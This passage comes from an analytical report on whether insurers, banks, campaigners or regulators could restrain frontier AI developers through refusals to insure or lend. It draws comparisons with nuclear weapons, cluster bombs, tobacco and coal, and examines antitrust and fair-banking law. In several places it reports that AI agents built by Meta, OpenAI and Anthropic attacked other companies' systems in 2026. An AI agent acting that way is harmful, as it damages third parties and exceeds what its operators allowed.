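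A pause long enough to stop Anthropic's growth would be much harder. If its revenue stayed at $67 billion a year and its non-computing costs at about $21 billion, it would fall short by about $24 billion in the first year. From late 2027, when its commitments average about $120 billion a year, it would fall short by about $74 billion a year. Its $239 billion would last until roughly 2030. It would probably lose customers to rivals that kept going, so the money would run out sooner.

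The notes to Broadcom could make such a pause easier, because Anthropic could use them to defer up to $42 billion of rent. But if the pause caused Anthropic to miss its revenue conditions, Broadcom would charge 13% on any notes Anthropic issued during that time. A lender could make pausing easier by promising to keep the lower rate if an independent evaluator had recommended the pause. If Anthropic deferred $10 billion of rent for a year, that promise would save it about $400 million.

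## Does a refusal to insure or lend stigmatize an industry?

Insurers and lenders have little power to make a rich AI developer change what it does. They could still damage its reputation if people took a refusal to mean that respectable firms don't deal with it. Banks and investors have refused to deal with makers of cluster bombs on these grounds, but insurers also turn away plenty of clients without harming those clients' reputations.

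### When is a refusal a moral judgment?

One way to tell whether a refusal stigmatizes an industry is to ask whether better information or more money would change the answer. An insurer that can't price a chatbot's mistakes today might cover them after ten years of claims records, so its refusal reflects a lack of information rather than disapproval. Similarly, ordinary American home insurance excludes floods, and people don't take this as a moral judgment on living near a river. But an insurer that objects to cluster bombs on principle is accusing the manufacturer of doing wrong, and would turn it away even if it had a perfect accident record and offered double the premium.

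Insurers' motives are often less principled. Carradori and colleagues argue that an insurer may refuse a weapons or tobacco company only to protect its own reputation. The public can't easily distinguish this from a moral objection, since people hear only the reason the insurer gives.

The motive for a refusal affects whether the refusal or the stigma comes first. An insurer that refuses clients to avoid embarrassment has no reason to refuse an industry that nobody disapproves of. Such a refusal can spread a stigma or make it more official, but it is unlikely to create one.

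### Nuclear weapons

Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign by the Dutch peace group PAX, lists financial institutions that avoid the makers of nuclear weapons. Its *Moving Away from Mass Destruction* (2023) found 109, including banks, pension funds and insurers. Of these, 55 refuse any involvement, and the other 54 have rules with exceptions, some of which still allow large investments.

The campaign had counted 35 such institutions in 2014 and 77 in 2019. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021, although no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. A year later, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN, 2022) put the number at 101 and reported that many institutions cited the treaty as a reason. The treaty probably helped, but more than half of the growth between 2014 and 2023 came before it took effect. Some of the growth may also reflect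 better counting, because a few newly listed institutions could have had their rules for years.

Nuclear weapons manufacturers have continued to operate. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Investing in the Arms Race*, published in April 2026, found 301 institutions with significant financial ties to 25 companies that work on nuclear weapons, up from 260 in the previous report. Investors held more than $709 billion of the companies' shares and bonds, an increase of $195 billion. Rising share prices may account for much of that, but banks also provided almost $30 billion more in loans and help with selling securities. The companies sell to governments, which seldom care whether investors such as Dutch pension funds approve. Honeywell has nuclear weapons contracts that could be worth $75 billion or more.

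ICAN argues that the institutions on the list demonstrate the stigma attached to nuclear weapons. The list does show that many financial firms disapprove of the weapons, or think their customers do. But people were horrified by nuclear weapons long before any bank had a policy on them, so it is poor evidence that refusing finance caused the stigma.

Some institutions have since relaxed their rules. Withers (2025) reported in *Allianz Global Investors Scraps Nuclear, Military Exclusions to Back Europe Rearmament* that the investment arm of the insurer Allianz decided to let its sustainable funds buy shares in companies that earn more than 10% of their revenue from military equipment. It also dropped a rule barring the funds from nuclear weapons activities. The weapons were as destructive as before, but European governments were rearming and wanted private money to help. A refusal on principle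 can evidently end when public opinion changes, just as an actuarial refusal can end when the data improve.

### Cluster bombs

Cluster bombs scatter many smaller bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. A treaty agreed in 2008 bans these weapons. In 2009, the Stop Explosive Investments campaign began pressing financial institutions to drop the manufacturers. By 2017 it had counted 88 institutions with policies against investing in them, according to its *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*. Ten countries had also made such investments illegal, so some of the 88 may simply have been obeying the law.

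The best evidence that pressure from investors changed a company's conduct comes from Singapore Technologies Engineering, the country's only manufacturer of cluster munitions, which announced in November 2015 that it had stopped making them. According to Human Rights Watch (2016), its president said the company made the decision after investors repeatedly asked about its position on weapons banned by international law. The Convention on Cluster Munitions gave the investors a standard to cite, so the case is also evidence that treaties can influence companies.

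The American company Textron is a harder case. In August 2016 it announced that it would stop making its cluster bomb, the last one manufactured in the United States. *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016) reports that the company told regulators it was stopping because of reduced orders and the difficulty of getting government approval for sales in the "current political environment". Three months earlier the US government had suspended transfers of cluster bombs to Saudi Arabia, which had used Textron's weapon in Yemen. The Pentagon had not budgeted for new cluster bombs since 2007.

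Textron's spokesman defended its cluster bomb as "smart" and "reliable", according to AFP's *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016). The company also had plenty of investors. That year, 49 financial institutions had about $12.4 billion invested in it.

Finance may still have played a part. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* quotes an analyst who thought the weapon had limited which foreign funds could own Textron's shares, and that dropping it could allow funds in most of Europe to buy them. But the analyst was describing a benefit of the decision, not Textron's reasons for it.

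Textron could give up cluster bombs and become acceptable to nearly everyone because they were a small part of a business that also makes Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters. Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't do the same, because nearly all their revenue comes from the models that critics object to. Google and Meta could in principle stop building frontier models and keep their advertising businesses, but they would be giving up something far more important to them than cluster bombs were to Textron.

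Reported investment in an industry can fall without investors selling their shares, though campaigners sometimes cite such falls as a sign of success. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2018) reported that global investment in cluster bomb makers had dropped from $31 billion to $9 billion in a year. Much of the drop came from Textron and its supplier Orbital ATK leaving the list because they had stopped production, so investments in them were no longer counted even if investors kept their shares.

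No American company had resumed making cluster bombs by February 2026, according to a joint statement published by the Quaker lobby group FCNL (2026). But the wider stigma is weakening. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that Israel has resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense, and that there is evidence the United States intends to make the weapons again. Lithuania left the treaty banning them in 2025, but no country has been confirmed to have made or used cluster bombs while it was a member. The treaty seems to have restrained its members more than the stigma has restrained other countries.

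### AXA and tobacco

In May 2016 the French insurer AXA announced that it would end its roughly €1.8 billion of tobacco investments by selling €200 million of shares immediately, buying no more tobacco bonds and letting the €1.6 billion of bonds it already held run out (AXA, 2016). It cited World Health Organization figures that tobacco killed six million people a year. The announcement also quoted the head of an international cancer organisation, who said that investing in an industry that kills its customers was "simply the wrong thing to do".

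AXA also stopped insuring tobacco companies and later extended the restriction to AXA XL, its new division for large commercial risks (AXA, 2018). AXA (2018) estimated that its restrictions on coal, oil sands, Arctic drilling, tobacco and controversial weapons would together cost AXA XL more than €100 million in premiums. Giving up that revenue makes the refusals more convincing as a moral statement.

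AXA also had commercial reasons to sell its tobacco holdings. DW's *Insurer Axa ditches tobacco investment* (2016) cites a Financial Times report that they increasingly clashed with its image as a health insurer, and the head of AXA's corporate responsibility unit called tobacco a "sunset industry". GlobalCapital's *Smoking is less cool after Axa snub* called it unthinkable that AXA was leaving because the industry was in decline, since an index of tobacco shares had risen from below 100 in 2002 to above 400 in 2016. Tobacco was a good investment when AXA sold it, which makes the moral explanation more believable.

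By the time AXA acted, doctors had known for decades that smoking kills, and smoking already had a bad reputation. AXA's decision added a large financial company to a long list of critics. AXA didn't expect to change the industry by itself, and its chief executive, Thomas Buberl, wrote in 2018 that "only a collective action can bring about change". Tobacco companies had prospered through three decades of smaller divestments, so there is little reason to think that losing one insurer hurt them.

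### How do the AI exclusions compare?

Insurers have explained their AI exclusions very differently. They say they lack claims data, can't tell how much a single faulty model might cost them, and expect disputes over what caused a loss. Mosaic, a specialist insurer, covers some software that contains AI but not the risks of large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its head of European cyber insurance, Dennis Bertram, told the Financial Times that the technology was "too much of a black box". Mosaic's exclusion singles out the kind of system that frontier AI developers build, but the reason it gives is that it can't see how the technology works.

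The exclusions would also be a strange way to condemn anyone. A moral refusal singles out the wrongdoer, as AXA did with cigarette makers, whereas many businesses that get an AI exclusion have only bought software that their competitors also use. A hardware chain with a chatbot could lose cover under the same clause as the company that trained the model. Berkley's clause can even leave a company without cover after criminals use AI against it.

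Insurers don't treat AI as a single risk. In a study summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen judged that insurers could cover operational errors with clear causes and limited losses. Failures that hit many organisations at once, losses with unclear responsibility, and extreme events with no precedent were much harder to insure. The same model could cause both kinds of loss, so an insurer that covers its small errors but excludes its widespread failures is judging the size of the losses, not whether the developer should have built the model.

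Frontier AI has no equivalent of the cluster bomb treaty or the scientific evidence against smoking. Many researchers think the most capable models could be catastrophic, while others think the danger is exaggerated. An insurer that refused developers on principle would have to defend its own view in that dispute, and few would want to.

### What did the press make of the exclusions?

Some journalists have read the exclusions as a judgment on AI. After the Financial Times report on AIG, Great American and Berkley, the technology news site Futurism described the insurers as "begging" regulators. It called insurance companies the closest thing in business to rational actors and concluded that their reluctance to insure AI was not a comforting sign.

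A refusal to insure an industry doesn't necessarily mean that insurers, who are experts on risk, consider it dangerous. Insurers mostly said they couldn't estimate the danger, and an insurer that knew a risk was high could charge more instead of refusing coverage.

Anthropic's share sale prompted similar coverage. The word "admits" in the headline of Sellers (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, makes the disclosure sound like a confession. The article's summary also mentions a Federal Trade Commission investigation and a copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover. A reader could easily take the lack of insurance as another mark against the company. Investors evidently didn't, since they ordered several times more shares than were available.

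CSIS calls the exclusions a "retreat" and sees them as a market failure for the government to fix. On this reading, insurers are letting down a useful industry, which is almost the opposite of stigmatizing it.

None of these accounts describes AI developers as immoral. People can think an activity is dangerous without disapproving of those who do it. They see mountaineering this way because climbers mostly risk their own lives. But the greatest dangers of frontier AI would fall on people who never agreed to them, and a campaign could use that to accuse developers of acting immorally.

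### Could "uninsurable" become an accusation?

Insurers have made this kind of argument about the climate. AXA (2017) warned that a world 4°C hotter "will no longer be insurable". The claim is partly actuarial, because it concerns losses too large and frequent for insurers to bear, but AXA also gave it as a reason to make climate action a top priority.

Coal campaigners then used AXA's decisions to judge and shame its competitors. On the same occasion AXA said it would stop insuring new coal projects, and Insure Our Future's *AXA sets the bar for fossil fuel divestment* praised the policy as a "bold new standard" while criticising American and German insurers for lagging behind.

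A campaign against AI developers could argue that no insurer will sell a developer enough cover for the worst disaster its models might cause, and that the developer couldn't pay for that disaster itself. Its victims would then bear most of the cost, though they haven't agreed to the risk and don't share in the profits. The campaign could conclude that imposing this risk is wrong, and that the developer should stop until it can cover the risk or reduce it.

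The point about consent gives the argument its moral force. Insurers supply only the first step, which Anthropic has already partly conceded in its prospectus.

However, AI campaigners would have a harder job than coal campaigners did. Insurers that left coal usually gave the climate as a reason, so campaigners could quote them. Insurers that exclude AI would probably say that campaigners had misunderstood them, and many hope to sell AI cover and insure data centres. The claim that AI is uninsurable could also go out of date. If a group of insurers began selling $5 billion policies, developers could cite them as proof that their critics were wrong, even if the models were no safer.

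A politician who hears that AI is uninsurable may instead conclude that developers need a government backstop, like the one Congress gave nuclear plants. That would take away the campaigners' argument without removing the danger. Campaigners would do better to argue that developers shouldn't impose a risk they can't pay for, whoever insures it.

### Did insurers or banks drop developers after the 2026 incidents?

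In the summer of 2026, Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that its AI agents had attacked other companies' systems. If insurers and banks were going to refuse on principle to do business with AI developers, this was a likely time.

Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, published in late August, found that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were generally clarifying how their cyber policies applied to AI, not adding exclusions. It drew on interviews with eight executives at major companies and with analysts. QBE said it regarded AI as amplifying existing cyber risks, and Beazley said it was developing new cover.

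Some executives told Reuters that parts of the insurance industry were discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a failure in a single model caused losses at many organisations. Another would apply when an AI agent worked as designed but made a costly decision. Both would depend on the kind of loss rather than on who built the model.

By December, cyber insurers had still not widely adopted exclusions that would have left a victim like Hugging Face uncovered, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the British law firm Stewarts. The firm expects brokers and clients to resist such exclusions fiercely, since they could make a cyber policy almost worthless. Many insurers already exclude attacks by foreign states, following instructions that Lloyd's of London issued in 2022 and 2024. That change removed cover for victims of those attacks, and nobody thought it stigmatized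 them.

A developer whose agent carries out an attack may have less cover than it expected, even if no insurer has refused to insure it. Stewarts says the developer's own cyber policy won't automatically pay for damage to someone else, and its errors and omissions policy will generally require someone to show that the developer did something wrong.

Insurers may become stricter with companies that use agents carelessly. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests that a business should be ready to name a person responsible for each autonomous system and to show what the system can access. Businesses that can't may face higher premiums, exclusions or less cover. A business could escape this discipline by improving its controls.

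A search of news coverage from July 15, 2026 onward for insurers' reactions to the Hugging Face attack, and another of coverage from August 1 onward for insurers refusing AI companies, found no insurer that had publicly refused or restricted a named developer. The searches did not cover banks. However, banks still gave Anthropic its credit facility and helped finance its October chip deal after the disclosures, so at least the largest banks weren't avoiding it. Less is publicly known about OpenAI's lenders.

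Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed rising costs for directors and officers insurance. Companies usually pay more for this cover when they sell shares to the public, so the increase may have had nothing to do with rogue agents, and a higher price is not a refusal to insure.

An insurer may have privately refused to cover a developer, or may be waiting to decline the next annual renewal. These possibilities are relevant to whether insurers can discipline developers, but a refusal can't stigmatize anyone unless people hear about it.

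Anthropic seems to expect damage to its reputation to come from something other than a refusal to insure or lend. It warned investors that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This would be a stigma, because the public would blame every developer for one company's failure. Insurers and banks might then leave to protect their own reputations, as some insurers left coal, and their departure would make the industry look worse. The 2026 incidents caused no reported damage to the companies attacked, according to Reuters, so they were a mild test of how insurers and banks would react to a disaster.

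## Who could organize a withdrawal, and what law limits it?

No insurer or bank has publicly dropped a frontier AI developer on its own initiative, so a withdrawal would probably need an organizer. Campaigners, financial firms or governments could try, but the law restricts some of them much more than others.

### What have campaigners asked for?

Campaigns against AI developers grew quickly in 2026, but they mainly addressed their demands to legislators, courts and the developers. In June, more than 520 organisations asked Congress to halt approval and construction of very large data centres, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). One of them, Americans for Financial Reform, works to change how banks behave, yet it had taken the same demand to Congress six months earlier, according to *AFR Joins Nationwide Push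 Demanding Congress Pass a Moratorium* (2025). Hundreds of people later marched through London for a pause in developing advanced AI, according to Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a San Francisco court to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Days later, critics who agree on little else signed "The MisAnthropic Statement", accusing Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors and the public. Dellinger (2026, *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*) notes that the wording was vague enough for almost anyone to sign. The statement came out just before Anthropic's share sale, when a demand on the company's banks would have received the most publicity.

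No group appears to have asked insurers or banks to refuse to serve a frontier AI developer. A January 2026 letter to the US Treasury Secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), raised the "massive amounts of debt" behind data centres, but it was about the danger to the financial system if AI companies can't repay, not whether they deserve the money.

Campaigners may find AI developers easier to target than their insurers and lenders. Coal companies run thousands of mines and power stations, but a few dozen insurers and banks served most of them, so it made sense to press the insurers and banks. In AI, five or so developers can borrow from hundreds of lenders, and a campaigner who wants to embarrass OpenAI can do it directly.

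Campaigns against banks have also had disappointing results lately. In 2024 protesters spent months outside Citigroup's headquarters in New York, sometimes blocking the door, to stop the bank from funding fossil fuels. Citigroup's fossil fuel financing rose the next year, and activists have been dropping their old tactics, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Deals Have Net-Zero Activists Axing Playbook* (2026).

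A group organizing a withdrawal could start with the insurers' own customers. Claims Journal (2020) reported that about 60 American businesses, including Patagonia and Ben & Jerry's, wrote to their insurers that year asking them to stop covering and investing in fossil fuels. Businesses that buy millions of dollars of ordinary insurance could send a similar letter about AI. They would need to ask for something an outsider can check, such as no new data centre loans to a developer that keeps independent evaluators out, because a request to "stop supporting reckless AI" would leave each bank to decide what reckless means.

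American law gives campaigners a lot of freedom to organize boycotts. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to win civil rights did not have to pay for the business the merchants lost through peaceful protest. People who closed their accounts at a bank because it lent to OpenAI would be in a similar position. Competing businesses that boycott together have much less protection. In 1990 the Court ruled against a group of Washington, D.C., lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, even though they argued that higher fees would give defendants a better defence.

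### Which joint refusals does antitrust law forbid?

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a company acting alone can generally choose its own customers, so one bank can refuse to lend to Anthropic for any reason that no other law prohibits.

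Suppose Bank A announces that it won't finance a developer without an outside safety audit, and Bank B copies the policy because it expects its own customers to ask for the same thing. That is lawful because each bank made its own decision. If the two banks had agreed beforehand not to lend, they would have organised a group boycott. Courts condemn some boycotts automatically and judge others by their effect on competition, so the legal risk grows with the banks' combined market share.

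A campaigner can accidentally turn a lawful withdrawal into an unlawful one. If she tells Bank A that Bank B will withdraw if Bank A does, and takes Bank A's answer back to Bank B, a court may decide that the banks reached an agreement through her.

| Conduct | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One bank stops lending to a developer | Lawful |
| Several banks copy a rival's published policy, each for its own reasons | Lawful, though a court may look for signs of a hidden agreement |
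| The banks in one syndicated loan require a safety audit for that loan | Usually lawful if each bank remains free to lend separately |
| Rival banks agree that none of them will lend without an audit | Risky, and more so if they control much of the market |
| A campaigner carries conditional promises between rival banks | Risky for the banks and for the campaigner |
| Banks jointly ask Congress to require audits | Lawful |

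Banks that jointly refused to fund a dangerous AI model probably could not defend themselves under US antitrust law by citing safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard that argument from an engineering society, which said its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous low-cost work. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. European regulators are a little more flexible. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines say that competition law does not generally prevent companies from agreeing to follow a binding international treaty. This would help banks that agree not to finance cluster bombs, which a treaty bans, but no such treaty covers frontier AI.

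Insurers have a partial exemption from federal antitrust law, because states regulate them, but it doesn't cover boycotts. The Supreme Court explained what counts as a boycott in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), a case about the same standard liability form that now has optional AI exclusions. States accused insurers and London reinsurers of conspiring in the 1980s to make the Insurance Services Office cut pollution cover and other protection from the form. The Court said that jointly insisting on certain terms is not in itself a boycott, but refusing a client's unrelated business to force it to accept those terms is. Verisk's AI exclusions look safe by this standard, since each insurer decides whether to use them. Reinsurers would risk a lawsuit if they agreed to refuse all business, including fire and motor, from any insurer that still covered chatbots.

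### How did the net-zero alliances fall apart?

Eight large insurers, including AXA, Allianz and Munich Re, founded the UN-sponsored Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in 2021. Members promised to bring the emissions linked to their insurance business to net zero by 2050. Each set its own interim targets, and none had to stop insuring coal or oil. About 30 insurers eventually joined.

Munich Re left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in March 2023, citing "material antitrust risks", and Zurich and Hannover Re soon followed. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members suggesting that it might be breaking antitrust law. They blamed the alliance for higher insurance and petrol prices and demanded documents. Within two weeks Swiss Re, AXA, Allianz, SCOR and Lloyd's had left. The alliance stopped requiring members to set targets that summer, and in 2024 the UN replaced it with a discussion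 forum.

The banks' version, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, lasted longer and had over 140 members at its peak, according to Castanet's *Mark Carney-launched Net-Zero Banking Alliance votes to shut down*. The six biggest American banks left around the time of Donald Trump's return to office. When Morgan Stanley left, politicians were claiming that any joint limit on fossil fuel finance could break antitrust rules (TRT World's *Morgan Stanley leaves climate coalition, days before Trump takes office*). Canadian banks followed in January 2025, and HSBC, UBS and Barclays left in the summer. The remaining members voted to close the alliance that October. A smaller alliance of stock exchanges, auditors and data providers stopped operating independently in January 2026 (Grogan-Fenn 2026, *NZFSPA Reshaped*).

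No court ruled that either alliance had broken the law, but the threat of legal action was enough to make insurers leave, because a European insurer gained little from membership and could have spent years answering subpoenas in states where it sells insurance. Companies' individual climate policies lasted longer. Allianz and Zurich kept their coal restrictions after leaving, and TriplePundit's *As the Net-Zero Banking Alliance Fades Into History, Biodiversity Takes Center Stage* describes banks pursuing climate plans on their own to avoid accusations of collusion.

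### The Texas coal case

In November 2024, Texas and other Republican-led states sued the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, which hold large stakes in competing American coal companies. The states allege that the three used those shares to make the companies mine less coal, and that this raised electricity prices.

Vanguard settled in February 2026, paying $29.5 million and promising not to use its shares to direct companies' strategies or threaten to sell them to influence companies' conduct (Kelley Drye 2026, *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit*). BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the suit, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have supported. They argued that the chain from their investments to household electricity bills "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties" (Perera 2026, *BlackRock, State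 Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*). In November 2026 the judge narrowed the case but let Iowa and Nebraska continue with claims on behalf of their electricity consumers (Jarvis 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*).

The case is about shareholders, so it won't settle whether banks may refuse to lend. But AI campaigners might ask for something close to what the states allege. The same asset managers own shares in several companies that build or finance frontier models. If those managers agreed to press all of the companies to slow down together, the companies would produce less than they would in competition, which is what the states say happened with coal.

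Texas has also punished financial firms without going to court. A 2021 law stopped state bodies from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels, and the state blacklisted BlackRock until 2025. *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that the firm has since recovered its standing while investing in data centres and gas plants, and that it gave $30 million to train Texan electricians. State politicians who want data centres would have a motive to treat a boycott of AI developers as they treated a boycott of oil.

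### Can officials push insurers and banks to withdraw?

After a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, urged insurers and banks to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA). Her department was also investigating insurance sold to NRA members, some of which covered intentional shootings. According to *Gun-speech case fails on qualified immunity* (2025), Lloyd's of London met with the department and then told its underwriters to end all NRA-related insurance and sell no more. The NRA alleged that Vullo had offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's helped her weaken gun groups.

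In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Vullo had violated the First Amendment if the allegations against her were true. Officials can't coerce a private company into punishing someone for views the government dislikes. They can still criticise a group, argue that decent firms should avoid it, and prosecute insurers that break the law. An argument can be hard to tell from a threat when the speaker regulates the listener. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences for refusing.

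The NRA won on the principle but got no money from Vullo. In July 2025 the appeals court gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials who violate rights that were not clearly established at the time (Second Circuit, *NRA v. Vullo*, 2025). The court reasoned that the link between lawful enforcement against an insurer and an injury to the NRA's speech was "markedly attenuated" (Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program*, 2025). In February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). An official who did the same today would find immunity harder to claim, because the 2024 decision is now precedent.

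*Vullo* protects speech much more clearly than conduct. If a regulator pressed banks to drop a developer because its agents kept breaking into other companies' computers, the developer couldn't easily claim that the regulator was punishing its opinions. That claim would be stronger if the developer had recently campaigned against a bill the regulator supported.

The US government has already tried to cut a frontier AI developer off from other businesses, in this case because officials objected to its safety rules. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every company that does business with the military to end all commercial ties with Anthropic, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Taken literally, the order would have covered any bank or insurer with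 a military contract. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures while the case continued, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). She later found them "illegal and baseless" (WNYC, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

### Fair-access rules

The Trump administration has meanwhile been targeting banks that refuse customers for their own reasons. In August 2025 the president signed an executive order on fair banking. The order directs regulators to act against banks that restrict a customer over political or religious beliefs, or over lawful business that the bank "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons", in the definition from Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank “Debanking Activities”* (2026).

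The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then examined the nine largest. Its preliminary findings, OCC (2025), listed nine restricted sectors, including coal, firearms, private prisons and tobacco, but not frontier AI. Its final report in October 2026 described a "snowball effect", in which banks under pressure from activists and politicians restricted an industry to avoid looking out of step with their peers. This resembles the tipping point that divestment campaigners hope for, but the OCC considers it a fault.

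The OCC didn't find that any bank had broken the law (National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices*). It can still consider a bank's record when the bank applies for a licence, and the federal consumer finance regulator has opened its own inquiry. Florida, Tennessee and Idaho have passed fair-access laws (Mondaq's *Federal And State Efforts Intensify Focus On 'Debanking'*). The OCC says state laws led many banks to replace outright bans on industries with closer reviews in 2023 and 2024. Some of the coal policies that reduced lending before 2021 may therefore be weaker now.

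Under these rules, a bank's reason for refusing a loan matters more than the refusal itself. Suppose a bank declines to lend Anthropic $1.25 billion. If it records that the company has $900 billion of commitments and a short history, it has made an ordinary credit decision. If it records that building superintelligence is wrong, it has given the regulator evidence against itself. A sensible bank would record the financial reason whatever it thought, and its refusal would then carry no stigma, because the public would hear only about cash flow.

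Since April 2026, a related rule has barred the OCC and the FDIC from criticising a bank over reputation risk, or encouraging it to drop a customer solely for lawful but politically disfavoured business, according to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). A repeat of Operation Choke Point would violate this rule. Regulators may still object if a bank has lent too much to one developer. The rule doesn't apply to insurers, which answer mainly to the states, and a different administration could repeal it.

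### What happens when the law requires a refusal?

Governments can avoid most of these problems by passing a law. Insurers that obey a statute aren't colluding, and no domestic rival can legally pick up the business. The best-known examples come from oil shipping, where a group of mutual insurers based mostly in Europe covers about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

Some of Iran's customers kept importing its oil despite the 2012 sanctions on insuring the tankers that carried it. Japan's parliament authorised government guarantees of up to $7.6 billion per tanker, and Iranian insurers covered some other voyages.

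From December 2022, sanctions on Russia allowed insurers in the G7 countries and the EU to cover Russian crude only if the buyer had paid $60 a barrel or less. Russia and its traders responded by assembling hundreds of ageing tankers that don't use Western insurance. Some have cover from Russian companies, and others have papers from insurers that nobody can trace. In January 2025 one of these tankers, the *Eventin*, lost power and drifted off the German coast with about 99,000 tonnes of oil on board. By late 2025 the EU had blacklisted more than 500 ships.

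The insurance rules made Russian oil more expensive to ship, but they also moved much of the trade to ships that are more likely to have an accident and whose owners are less likely to pay for the damage. A developer that lost respectable insurers and lenders might similarly end up with backers who never ask about safety. The comparison is limited because a tanker can change its flag and its port, while a data centre in Texas stays under American law. A government willing to ban insurance for a domestic AI developer could more simply ban the training run, so sanctions are mainly useful against companies that a government can't regulate directly.

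### Could foreign insurers and lenders take over?

Whether a foreign insurer can replace a domestic one depends on who checks the policy. An American coal mine needs insurance that its state regulator will accept, so a cheap policy from an unknown foreign company won't keep it open. India accepted Russian insurers, so tankers could keep delivering there. No regulator checks whether a frontier AI developer has insurance for its models, so a developer could buy it from any insurer in the world or go without.

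Lenders are easier to replace with foreign capital. Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic, and Japan's SoftBank has been one of OpenAI's largest backers. The Gulf's state funds together manage several trillion dollars, so they could finance a $60 billion chip deal, though it would be a large commitment. They might want something in return, such as data centres on their own territory, where American regulators would have less control.

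Foreign financing doesn't always replace lost loans. Coal companies didn't make up for the bank loans they lost, even though some banks in China and elsewhere had no policy restricting coal lending. But those companies were often small and in a declining industry, whereas lenders have been competing to finance Anthropic.

Chinese banks and insurers are unlikely to rescue an American developer. Washington would worry about a Chinese lender with a claim on advanced chips, and Anthropic has refused since 2025 to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies. China matters more because its banks can keep financing Chinese developers. If a withdrawal by Western lenders slowed OpenAI and Anthropic, Chinese developers could catch up, and some of the risk would shift to them. American officials would use this argument against a withdrawal. It has some force, but it applies equally to a Western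 law that slowed development.

### Should banks and insurers have this power?

The simplest argument for allowing such refusals is that nobody has a right to other people's money. A bank that finances a project helps make it happen, and a banker who thinks the project could kill a great many people has good reason not to help. Outsiders can criticise the decision, and customers who disagree can leave. Refusals may also be the only restraint available while Congress does nothing, though that argument would weaken if the Democrats, who won control of Congress in November 2026, passed the regulation they have been calling for.

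Public Citizen, one of the groups suing the AI developers, argues that bank regulators should monitor the full range of risks that banks face, including risks to their reputation. A scandal can drive away depositors and cost a bank money, so reputation and finance are hard to separate.

The argument against is that governments insure banks' deposits and lend to them in a crisis, and that it is nearly impossible to run a company without an account. A few unelected executives could therefore shut down businesses that voters have chosen to permit. In one of the OCC's examples, PNC refused a credit line to a media company in 2021 after staff objected to its owners' conservative politics, and one employee wrote that the owners' opinions were "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values", according to Pathway's *Conservative, Christian groups were among those cited as ‘reputational risks’ by banks* (2026).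 In another, a bank turned away an education group that had endorsed Democrats. Customers often got no useful explanation, and the OCC thought that smaller businesses suffered most, while banks made exceptions for lucrative clients.

The OCC collected these cases under a presidential order and couldn't say how common they were. Consumer advocates see little evidence of a widespread problem, according to Bloomberg's *Nine large banks engaged in so-called debanking, says US regulator*. JPMorgan told Bloomberg that the OCC's report covered "a limited number of historical interactions".

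The objection is strongest when a bank refuses a current account or a small firm's only loan. A company with more than $100 billion in the bank isn't in that position, and a refusal over its safety record has little in common with a refusal over its owners' politics. A bank could reduce the remaining unfairness by publishing its rule, applying it to every developer, and telling a refused company what it would have to change. But those safeguards don't answer the complaint about elections. A withdrawal would be easy to defend if developers still had plenty of other lenders, but it would then achieve little. If it stopped them from training new models, it would amount to a ban, and the public would have a fair claim to make that decision itself.
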